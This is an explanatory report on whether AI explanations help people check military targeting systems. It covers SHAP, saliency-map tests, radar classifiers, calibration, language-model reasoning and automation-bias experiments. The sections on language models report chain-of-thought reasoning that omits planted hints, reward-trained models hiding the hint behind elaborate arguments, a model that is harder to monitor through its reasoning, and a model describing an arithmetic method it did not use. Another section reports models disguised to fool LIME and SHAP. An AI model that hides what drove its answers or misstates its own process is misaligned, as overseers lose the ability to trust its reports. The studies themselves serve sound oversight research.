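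The 0.3 measures how much the listing counted in the model's calculation, not whether the listing is true. Someone still has to check that, as with the warehouse's outdated entry.

Lundberg and Lee prove that these are the only shares with three properties: they add up to the score, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when its contribution to the model rises. But somebody still has to decide what the score "without the listing" means, because most models can't run with a blank field. Software usually fills the gap with values from other records, drawn either from all buildings or only from buildings that are equally hot. If most hot buildings are military sites, the second choice will usually fill the gap with the same listing, and the listing's share will shrink. Both choices are defensible, and they give different explanations of the same output.

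Nor do the shares reveal what would happen if the listing turned out to be false. Three quite different models give exactly the same explanation:

| How the model uses the features | Neither | Heat alone | Listing alone | Both | Shares (heat, listing) | Score if staff remove the listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly needs both | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adds them up | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.5 |
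| Either is enough | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.8 |

An analyst who finds that the listing is out of date needs the last column, and can't work it out from the shares. (The earlier example only assumed that the breakdown of the warehouse's score was faithful in this stronger sense.) *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2022) proves more generally that, for reasonably flexible models, including neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to changes in its input. The paper's simple alternative is to decide exactly what you want to know, then run the model on altered inputs. In this case that means one more run, with the listing removed.

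Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of feature sets to score doubles with each added feature. Two features need four scores, 20 need about a million, and 30 need over a billion. So in practice, software estimates the values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes several shortcuts, such as sampling the combinations or exploiting the structure of a particular kind of model.

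### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if the two-feature model flags anything that scores above 0.5, the explanation could be that without the military listing, the building would have scored 0.3 and the system would not have flagged it. This answers the analyst's question directly, and a commander can use it easily because it identifies a fact on which the recommendation depends.

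But there is usually more than one counterfactual. It is just as true that the score would have been 0.2 without the heat signature, and the software's designers have to decide which counterfactual the operator sees. Useful counterfactuals are harder to produce for images, because the smallest change that turns "launcher" into "lorry" may be a scatter of faint pixel changes that mean nothing to a person. A useful one would show the same vehicle on open ground, but someone would first have to make a realistic picture of it.

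Another approach shows the operator the training examples that the model rates as most similar to the new case. If five examples all show launchers parked beside trees, an operator might doubt the model's label for the new picture sooner than a heat map would prompt them to. But the model's measure of similarity need not match anything a person would notice, so the examples may look unrelated to the new picture or resemble it in a way that had no effect on the label. The training examples may also be mislabeled.

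### Models that people can read

Rudin thinks that much of this effort is misplaced when the stakes are high. A perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is right for 90% of cases, users can't tell which cases are in the other 10%. An explanation may also predict the model's outputs well while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica's journalists fitted a simple model to its outputs, found that race mattered in the simple model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. A simple model fitted to a target-ranking model's outputs could mislead investigators in the same way, by showing a building's district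 as the reason for a score that came from phone records.

Her alternative is to build models that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few points. She reports that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Using fewer inputs also leaves fewer chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one mistake.

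Readers of a simple model can also see what it leaves out. COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current offence is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Staff who could read the warehouse model could have seen, before it ranked any buildings, that it used the database category but not the date of the last review.

Rudin's case for interpretable models is strong for ranking models, which work on records with named fields. Her evidence comes from justice, power grids, health and finance, where she has never found a problem that needed a black box. Her case is weaker for image detectors. She accepts that deep networks have brought major gains in computer vision, though she argues that designers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy. Even an interpretable model will rank a food store as a munitions depot if it relies on an outdated database category.

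She is scathing about a chart from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The chart is not based on data and has no units on its axes. It appeared in the call for proposals for DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. The programme funded deep networks that produce explanations along with their outputs, models with a readable structure, and methods that explain a black box from outside, as LIME does. In a 2021 retrospective, its managers, David Gunning and colleagues, reported that users preferred decisions with explanations to decisions alone, but that no single solution suited everyone because different users need different explanations.

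### Scrambling the network to test the heat map

A heat map can outline a launcher convincingly even if the outline comes from the photograph and not from anything the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and computed the heat map again. The scrambled network can no longer recognise anything, so a map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal. They scrambled Inception in 17 stages, starting at the output end, and in another series scrambled one layer at a time. In the second test, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new pictures, so their heat maps should also have looked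 different from those of a properly trained network.

Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which measures how much each pixel affects the score, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which draws crisp outlines, and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed when the weights were random. Selvaraju and colleagues had proposed Guided Grad-CAM to make up for Grad-CAM's coarse grid, but the extra detail came largely from the picture. Adebayo and colleagues got strikingly similar images from ordinary edge-detection software, which uses no model.

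Other methods, including Integrated Gradients, gave mixed results. In the heat map for a test photograph of a bird, the bird's shape remained visible after several stages of scrambling, although the pattern of positive and negative contributions had broken down. An operator would probably not have noticed the change. Judging a heat map by eye is therefore unsafe, even for an experienced operator.

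Some methods still fail the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three layers of the VGG16 network and found that SplitLRP's maps kept almost exactly the same ranking of pixels. By contrast, a new method in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) picked almost entirely different regions after scrambling, with an average overlap of 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 100 photographs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image network built to show the contribution of each patch, and its maps also changed substantially after scrambling. The 2018 result is therefore a warning about particular methods, and a buyer has to ask whether the method in the product passes the test.

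The answer can depend on how the tester measures similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which used medical images, one type of map looked like a clear failure on a common measure, with a similarity of 0.963 before and after scrambling. That measure is unreliable for smooth maps, though, and the same map looked like a pass when judged by its most important regions, of which only 0.109 overlapped, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task at hand.

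### Deliberate deception and honest disagreement

A supplier might also want to mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) took models that made decisions purely on race or sex, using records on defendants, crime rates and loan applicants, and disguised them so that the explanations looked innocent. In the simpler version, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature as the most important in 91 to 100% of test cases, and SHAP did so in 84 to 100%. A version with two decoy features worked less well on SHAP, succeeding in 67 to 71% of cases.

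The deception worked because LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial inputs, where it may behave differently than on real records. Models disguised against LIME agreed with the originals on all real cases, but those disguised against SHAP agreed on only 75 to 91%. The experiment did not cover image detectors, but it used the same sort of records as target-ranking models. A force that accepted a ranking model because its SHAP values looked sensible would be relying on the supplier's honesty as much as on the mathematics. Work on defences continues, including *SHLIME* (2025).

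Explanation methods can also disagree even when nobody is trying to mislead. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed about which features mattered. The data scientists who took part mostly resolved these disagreements with rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. Methods disagree about images too. In one example in *qZACH-ViT*, some methods traced a prediction to a narrow region at the bottom of a scan, while others spread the same prediction over a much larger area.

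Some of this disagreement is harmless. A Shapley share and a counterfactual measure different things, so they can differ and both be right. The danger is that an operator who sees only one explanation won't know that another method would have given a different one, and an investigator who tries several methods can pick the result that supports a preferred conclusion. Choosing the question and the method before looking at the results would limit that.

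### A radar classifier that recognised the background

Synthetic aperture radar can image the ground in any weather, which makes it valuable for finding vehicles. Researchers have tested classifiers for more than 25 years on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and recent networks score about 99%. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network on these images with the middle of each blanked out, leaving only a thin frame of ground around the edge. The network still identified the correct vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger set covering 40 civilian vehicles, a network given images without the vehicles scored 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

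These results show that a network can identify the vehicle from the background. They don't prove that a network trained on whole images does so, since networks trained on the vehicle alone did almost as well. Explanation methods provide evidence that some do. Shaya cites a 2018 study in which Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on the background for six of the ten vehicles.

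Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used Shapley values to measure how much radar target-recognition networks rely on the background. They divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background. Three parts give only eight combinations, so the exact calculation is easy. They still had to choose what to put in place of a missing part, and used faint random noise. Across eight networks, the background accounted for between 27% and 50% of the credit. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, also relied most on the background, which accounted for half of the credit, compared with only 27% for the vehicle.

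Relying on the background lowers accuracy when the scene changes. Shaya trained a network on two simple scenes from ATRNet-STAR, where its accuracy was 96.8%, and then tested it on factory, urban and woodland scenes, where its accuracy was 22.8%. Training on the vehicle alone raised the second figure to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. Most of the loss remained and must have had other causes. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied even more on the background in the standard tests.

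Better training can make a network rely less on the background. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) reduced the background's Shapley share from between 24% and 44% to below 10% in six networks. Attribution methods are probably most useful in military settings when engineers run them on thousands of test images, months before anyone is in danger, and fix the problems they find. An operator looking at a single heat map has neither the time nor the comparison cases to do this.

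### Calibrated confidence as an alternative

An operator might not need to know why the detector chose "launcher" if the number beside the label could be taken at face value. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the labels to which it gives a confidence of 0.9, about 90% should be correct. In symbols,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

To measure how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy, testers group its outputs by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its outputs that were correct. Suppose 100 alerts have a confidence of 0.9 and 70 of them are right, while another 100 have a confidence of 0.6 and 55 are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, and their average, weighted by group size, is 0.125. The US Air Force's experimental model, which reported 90% confidence and was right about 25% of the time, had a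 gap of about 0.65.

Calibration is often fairly easy to improve. Testers can take fresh examples with known answers and fit a correction, so that the screen shows 0.7 where the raw model gives 0.9. Unlike LIME, this adds almost no computing time when the system is in use. But the correction leaves the alerts in the same order, so it doesn't make the model better at telling launchers from lorries. At the port in the earlier example, where half of the 95 alerts were false, a detector that gave every alert a confidence of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help in choosing between them.

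It would also be wrong in both parts of the port, since 20% of the alerts beside the wood were real, compared with about 72% of those on open ground. Calibrating separately for each kind of terrain would fix that, if testers had enough examples of each and thought to separate them.

The harder problem is a case unlike anything in the test data. The German white paper's mock-up displays a warning and asks the user for help when the classifier's confidence is low, which works only if unfamiliar objects get low confidence. In another of Shaya's experiments, a network was trained on images of 30 vehicle types taken from the same steep angle as the test images, and on images of ten other types taken only from a much shallower angle. The network, which had no way to answer "unknown", identified just 9% of the test images of those ten types correctly and labelled 89.5% of them as one of the other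 30. Shaya describes these as confident misidentifications, but the study reports no confidence scores, so the confidence is a guess.

Shaya proposes that the system pass an image to an analyst when the angle from which the radar took it is far from the angles covered by the reference images for a candidate vehicle. The system has both pieces of information, so this remedy needs neither an explanation nor a better network.

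## What a language model's stated reasons show

A language model that ranks a warehouse above a fuel depot can also explain why. Its explanation may be right about the warehouse but wrong about how the model arrived at the ranking, or the reverse.

### What Maven's language model reportedly does

Military Times reported that Claude, embedded in Maven, ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Other reports describe Maven as a whole. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post wrote that Maven suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance, and the Guardian wrote that Maven uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. Parts of Maven are older than any language model, so these descriptions may not apply to Claude.

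Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) contradicts Military Times. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it says Claude does not directly recommend targets and mainly helps coordinate Maven's other parts. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says Claude scans and summarises documents. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation. Its *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes tools for analysing uploaded documents and building interactive assistants. It also cites Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, who said language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action.

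Officials have confirmed much less. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video reported by DefenseScoop that "advanced AI tools" sift data and that humans make the final decisions. In Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats it as undisputed that the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, since March 2025. Neither statement confirms that a language model ranks targets or drafts justifications. The supplier may also have changed. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reports that OpenAI has replaced Anthropic in Maven.

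Even the most cautious of these accounts matters here, because summaries leave things out. If a model condenses fifty reports on the port into one paragraph and drops the words "possibly disused", the lawyer who reads the paragraph will miss a reason to hesitate.

### Four things that look like reasons

When a language model puts the warehouse first on a list, staff may have up to four things that look like reasons for it.

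They can ask the model why, but it writes its justification after the answer. The ranking is then already part of the text the model is continuing. The model can make a good case for that ranking without any record of what led to it, and it could probably have made a good case for the fuel depot too.

A model generates its chain of thought before its answer and uses that text as input for what follows, so the chain can affect the ranking. But the network also does a lot of calculation that never appears as words, and some products show users only a summary of the chain.

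The model may also cite sources, such as a database entry or a satellite image. Finally, researchers with access to the network can measure its internal activity while it produces the ranking, and alter that activity to see what changes.

The justification, the chain of thought and the internal measurements are evidence about why the model ranked the warehouse first, while a citation is evidence about the warehouse itself.

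### Planting hints to test the chain of thought

The usual test of a chain of thought is to plant something in the prompt that changes the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman (2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They either reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always A, or added a suggested answer to the prompt. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks. Of the 426 explanations they read that supported biased answers, only one mentioned the bias.

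Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. Anthropic tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and kept the cases in which the hint made the model switch to the hinted answer. Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and R1's in 39%. When the hint was presented as information from unauthorised access, Claude's mentioned it in 41% of cases and R1's in 19%. The chains that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking argument does not show that the model has written down everything that mattered.

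Claude's reasoning usually left out one influence, which the researchers knew about because they had planted it. The percentages don't mean that three quarters of the reasoning was false.

In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained models on questions where the hint pointed to a wrong answer and the wrong answer earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned it in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time. Some chains of thought instead contained elaborate arguments for the wrong answer.

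A headquarters could give the model such a hint by accident. Suppose the prompt about the warehouse includes an email in which the commander calls it "the missile depot". The model ranks the warehouse first, and its stated reasons include the trucks, the database category and the distance to known launch sites, but not the email. The commander's view produced the draft, but staff would probably take the draft as independent support for that view.

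Other tests have found higher rates. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. But *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that Chua and Evans used only one set of questions and one kind of cue, a suggested answer. R1 therefore scores 39% or 59% depending on the test, and neither rate can be applied to a target folder.

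Researchers can also alter the chain itself and check whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* describes experiments that cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it. If someone replaces "munitions" with "rice" in the reasoning about the warehouse and the model still ranks it first, the ranking did not depend on that step. An engineer can do this in one extra run if the product gives access to the full chain.

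*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the hint test as a measure of faithfulness. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a chain may also mention a hint that had no effect, so searching the text for the hint can err in either direction. In the paper's own tests, the hint is that a Stanford professor favours a particular option, chosen at random from those the model did not pick without the hint. The objection is a good one if the question is whether the chain contains falsehoods. For a commander, however, a true but incomplete account can be as misleading as a false one. In the email example, every reason given could be accurate and the account still incomplete.

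OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than the model before it, so a buyer can't assume that newer models are easier to check this way.

### Looking inside the network

A language model's internal activity consists of very large sets of numbers, most of which mean nothing to a person on their own. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. This second network breaks the activity into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and shows which features strengthen or weaken others on the way to the output. The researchers then suppressed or boosted some features in the original model to check that the output changed as predicted.

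In one of their examples, the model added 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the units and carrying the one. It had not used that method, but someone reading only its text would have had no reason to suspect this, because the answer was right and the method was valid.

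This method gives better evidence about a model than anything the model writes, but it was far too slow for a headquarters to use. It gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. A prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work, and fifty intelligence reports contain tens of thousands of words. The second network also only approximates the first, so it has a version of the problem Rudin raised about simple explanations of complicated models.

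Access is another obstacle. Anthropic has the model and the specialists, but the Pentagon has the prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic has no direct visibility into how the Pentagon uses Claude. A limited monitor on Claude Gov gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic can't see those either. Anthropic and the Pentagon would probably have to cooperate to inspect the network's activity for one recommendation, and they are currently fighting each other in court. For now, internal inspection is more useful for testing a model before deployment than for explaining one target to the person about to approve it.

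### Why a citation can be checked

When a model writes "I ranked the warehouse first because of the trucks", the reader can check that explanation only against more text from the same model. A citation, by contrast, points to a document that existed before the model ran. Anyone with the right clearance can open the document and see whether it supports the claim, however the model came to write it.

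For the same reason, a citation doesn't explain the ranking. The model could have put the warehouse first because of the commander's email and then found a database entry to support that choice. The commander would still have a reason for the ranking that someone can check, which is what verification requires, but an engineer couldn't tell from the citation whether the next email will have the same effect.

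Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, would require a system advising Brazil's armed forces to give a justification for each recommendation that can be traced to the data sources consulted. They suggest measuring success as the fraction of recommendations that have a complete chain of evidence. That is worth measuring, but a system could score 100% by citing real documents that don't support its claims. Testers would also have to read the cited documents and count how many of the claims the documents support.

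Researchers have tested whether the sources that civilian systems cite support their answers. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check answers from four AI search engines. Only 51.5% of the sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Wu, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined medical answers in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support in the sources it cited, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

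Both studies tested models that are now old, on public web pages instead of intelligence files, so their figures give reason for caution but can't be used as estimates for Maven. Small error rates also add up over a document. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported and errors are independent, the chance that all the claims in a 20-claim justification are supported is only 36% (0.95²⁰).

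A wrong citation in a target folder is likely to point to a real document that doesn't support the claim. The cited report might read "trucks possibly linked to the navy" where the draft drops "possibly", or it might describe the warehouse next door. Software can catch invented quotations by confirming that a quoted sentence appears in the source, but someone still has to judge whether the sentence supports the claim.

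A model can also accurately cite a source that is out of date. NDTV's *Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped* reports a Bloomberg finding that the school in Minab was entered in Maven under an uncorrected classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility and became a recommended target. If a model had cited that record in a draft justification, the citation would have passed a check of its wording. Checking the cited documents also doesn't reveal a document that the draft leaves out. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and that others had missed the analyst's note.

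### Checking three claims in two minutes

Suppose a language model drafts this justification for the warehouse: "The building stores munitions. Trucks delivered anti-ship missiles there on Tuesday. No civilians work there at night." The system labels each claim as sourced, inferred or unsupported, and links the first to a database entry and the second to a satellite image. A reviewer has two minutes to check the claims. The times in this table are rough guesses and apply only if each link opens at the right place.

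| Claim | Label | What the reviewer does | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building stores munitions | Sourced | Opens the database entry and reads the category and review date (30 seconds) | The category is "munitions storage", but the last review was six years ago |
| Trucks delivered anti-ship missiles on Tuesday | Inferred | Opens the image (45 seconds) | Two covered trucks stood in the yard; their loads are not visible |
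| No civilians work there at night | Unsupported | Searches the folder for staff, shifts and night imagery (30 seconds) | Nothing in the folder supports or contradicts it |

The claim with the most reassuring label contained the most dangerous error. The entry supports the claim, as the label suggests, but only for conditions six years ago, before the navy moved out.

The reviewer has 15 seconds left and still doesn't know that the trucks carry rice. Two minutes was too short to establish what the building is, but long enough to find that the draft gives no current evidence of military use and to send back a question about what the building has held since the last review. A reviewer who had spent the two minutes reading the model's chain of thought might have found the reasoning entirely sensible.

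If the model assigns the labels, they need checking too, because they are also model output. A separate program can test whether a "sourced" claim has a link and whether the quoted words appear in the linked source. Checking whether a claim is sourced or inferred is harder to automate. A model could easily have labelled the missile delivery "sourced" because an image from Tuesday does show trucks, even though the delivery itself is an inference from that image.

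Checking at this pace is practical for short drafts. Checking a thousand targets a day at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, or three people on twelve-hour shifts. A fuller justification with 20 claims, at an average of 35 seconds per claim, would take nearly 12 minutes, and a thousand of them would need about 16 people. A headquarters that uses a model to write longer justifications therefore has to find more reviewers or accept that reviewers won't open most of the citations.

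A model could also help find what a draft leaves out. Probasco and colleagues mention REASON, a programme run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm and meant to evaluate and challenge analysts' conclusions. In the warehouse example, such a tool might search for documents that contradict each claim and find a food wholesaler's business listing with the same address. If the listing were irrelevant, the reviewer would have spent half a minute checking it. Finding nothing would be weak evidence that the building was still a depot, because the contrary document might be in a database that the tool can't search.

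## What people do with explanations when time is short

The reviewer who spent two minutes on the warehouse draft opened the links and sent back a question. Another reviewer might have read the same draft, found it sensible and approved it. Researchers have studied this choice in many experiments, mostly with civilians doing harmless tasks, and found that explanations help people catch a system's mistakes only under fairly narrow conditions.

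### Accepting and rejecting advice

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines reliance by what a person does with an AI system's output. Accepting a correct output or correcting a wrong one is appropriate reliance, accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance. The tendency to overrely is called automation bias, and the tendency to underrely is called algorithm aversion. Automation bias also covers errors of omission, when people miss something because the system gave no alert. Explanations can't help with those errors because there is no output to explain.

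The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and it can rise even when overall accuracy improves. Suppose a detector gives 100 labels, of which 90 are right. Without explanations, a reviewer accepts 81 of the 90 right labels and 4 of the 10 wrong ones, so 87 decisions are correct. With explanations, the reviewer accepts 87 of the right labels and 6 of the wrong ones, so 91 decisions are correct. But the reviewer has also accepted two more wrong labels, which means two more strikes on the wrong object if each accepted label leads to a strike.

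### How an explanation can make a wrong output more convincing

An explanation usually gives reasons for only one answer, and readers must make the effort to think of reasons for any other themselves. People also give too much weight to the first suggestion they see, an effect called anchoring. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) points out that people in a hurry may stop adjusting away from that suggestion too early. Some researchers think people trust an output more when it comes with an explanation, whatever the explanation contains. All these effects are just as strong when the output is wrong.

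In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations on tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews this was usually a set of highlighted words, and for the logic questions a short written argument. After screening, about 100 people remained in each version of each task.

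On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words supporting that answer reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in this task or the other two. In the beer and logic tasks, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

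For the logic questions, a researcher wrote an argument for every answer, including the wrong ones. A language model drafting the case for a target produces much the same kind of text.

Bansal and colleagues also found a weakness in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In those studies, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. Participants could therefore improve just by agreeing with the AI more often, whether or not they understood the explanations.

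The same problem affects the largest reviews of the evidence. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them produced gains when the person alone outperformed the AI and losses when the AI alone outperformed the person. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same analysis for generative AI with 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, they fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

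In the 2026 review, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This result seems to contradict Bansal and colleagues, but it doesn't show whether people used the explanations to find errors or followed a better AI more often. The comparison is also exploratory. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

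### Slowing people down and making checks cheap

If people accept wrong advice because they don't stop to think, a screen could be designed to make them think first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them.

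When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its advice followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people whose screens slowed them down. The first group found the right ingredient 8% of the time and the second group 27%. People without AI found it in 49% of the same cases, so slowing people down only partly offset the effect of the wrong advice. Accuracy across all meals was almost the same, at 56% with immediate advice and 57% with the slower designs.

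When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they least liked and trusted. A military buyer who asks operators which design they prefer could easily choose one that they do worse with when the AI is wrong.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. They tested this on 731 people across five studies. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The AI explained each answer with a line showing its route, and when the answer was wrong, the line went through a wall.

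In the small and medium mazes, the line made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance, because following a line is much easier than solving the maze. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did no better than no explanation. When the software coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. Offering a bonus of 50 cents rather than one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance.

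A drawn route is an unusually good explanation because a reader can see from it when the answer is wrong. A reader can't check the answer this way with a heat map on the timber lorry, because a bright patch over the crane could mean either a launcher or a lorry. The closest equivalent on a targeting screen is probably a link that opens the dated image or database entry behind a claim.

### Working against a clock

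None of those experiments put people under explicit time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues asked people to treat imaginary aliens by working through a list of rules about symptoms and medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but weaker one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main comparison, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some of them with a 60-second countdown for each patient. They saw the AI's advice and explanation either before answering or after giving a first answer.

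Without the countdown, the timing of the advice made little difference. With the countdown, people who saw the advice first worked faster but overrelied on it more than those who answered first. They also overrelied more than people who saw the advice first without a countdown. Overall accuracy was similar, so anyone who measured only speed and accuracy would have preferred to show the advice first.

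An earlier experiment with 159 people, who alternated between timed and untimed sessions, found no clear rise in overreliance under time pressure. One likely reason is that people kept working quickly in untimed sessions that followed timed ones. Military crews might do the same. After a week on urgent targets, for example, headquarters staff may keep treating planned ones as urgent.

People who overrelied on the AI in the first half of a session also tended to do so in the second half. Trainers could therefore plant known errors in exercises and give more practice to operators who accept them.

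### Evidence from future officers

Evidence from military tasks deserves more weight than results from beer reviews, but there is much less of it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of an AI or a human analyst. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators trust the AI more without making them better at spotting its errors.

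Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) ran the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then saw the advice and could change their answer.

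In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. These percentages appear to include rounds where the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the paper's statistical model estimates about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but this figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and about 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 519 easier rounds with advice. The paper's percentages are based on 516 rounds, so it seems to have counted almost all of them.

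The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the AI or analyst advising them had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. An inflated test record could mislead officers who take such records seriously.

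The experiment can't show that West Point's training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, did better in the practice rounds, and took part in 2025, three years after the civilians. Neither aircraft experiment gave people explanations, so both are evidence about automation bias, not about heat maps or written justifications.

Trained crews differ from all these participants. They know their task, have colleagues who can object, and face much higher stakes. In the 2026 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, crowd workers gained less from AI than other people, so online experiments may understate how much a skilled user can benefit. But Buçinca and colleagues point out that experts also take mental shortcuts in critical decisions.

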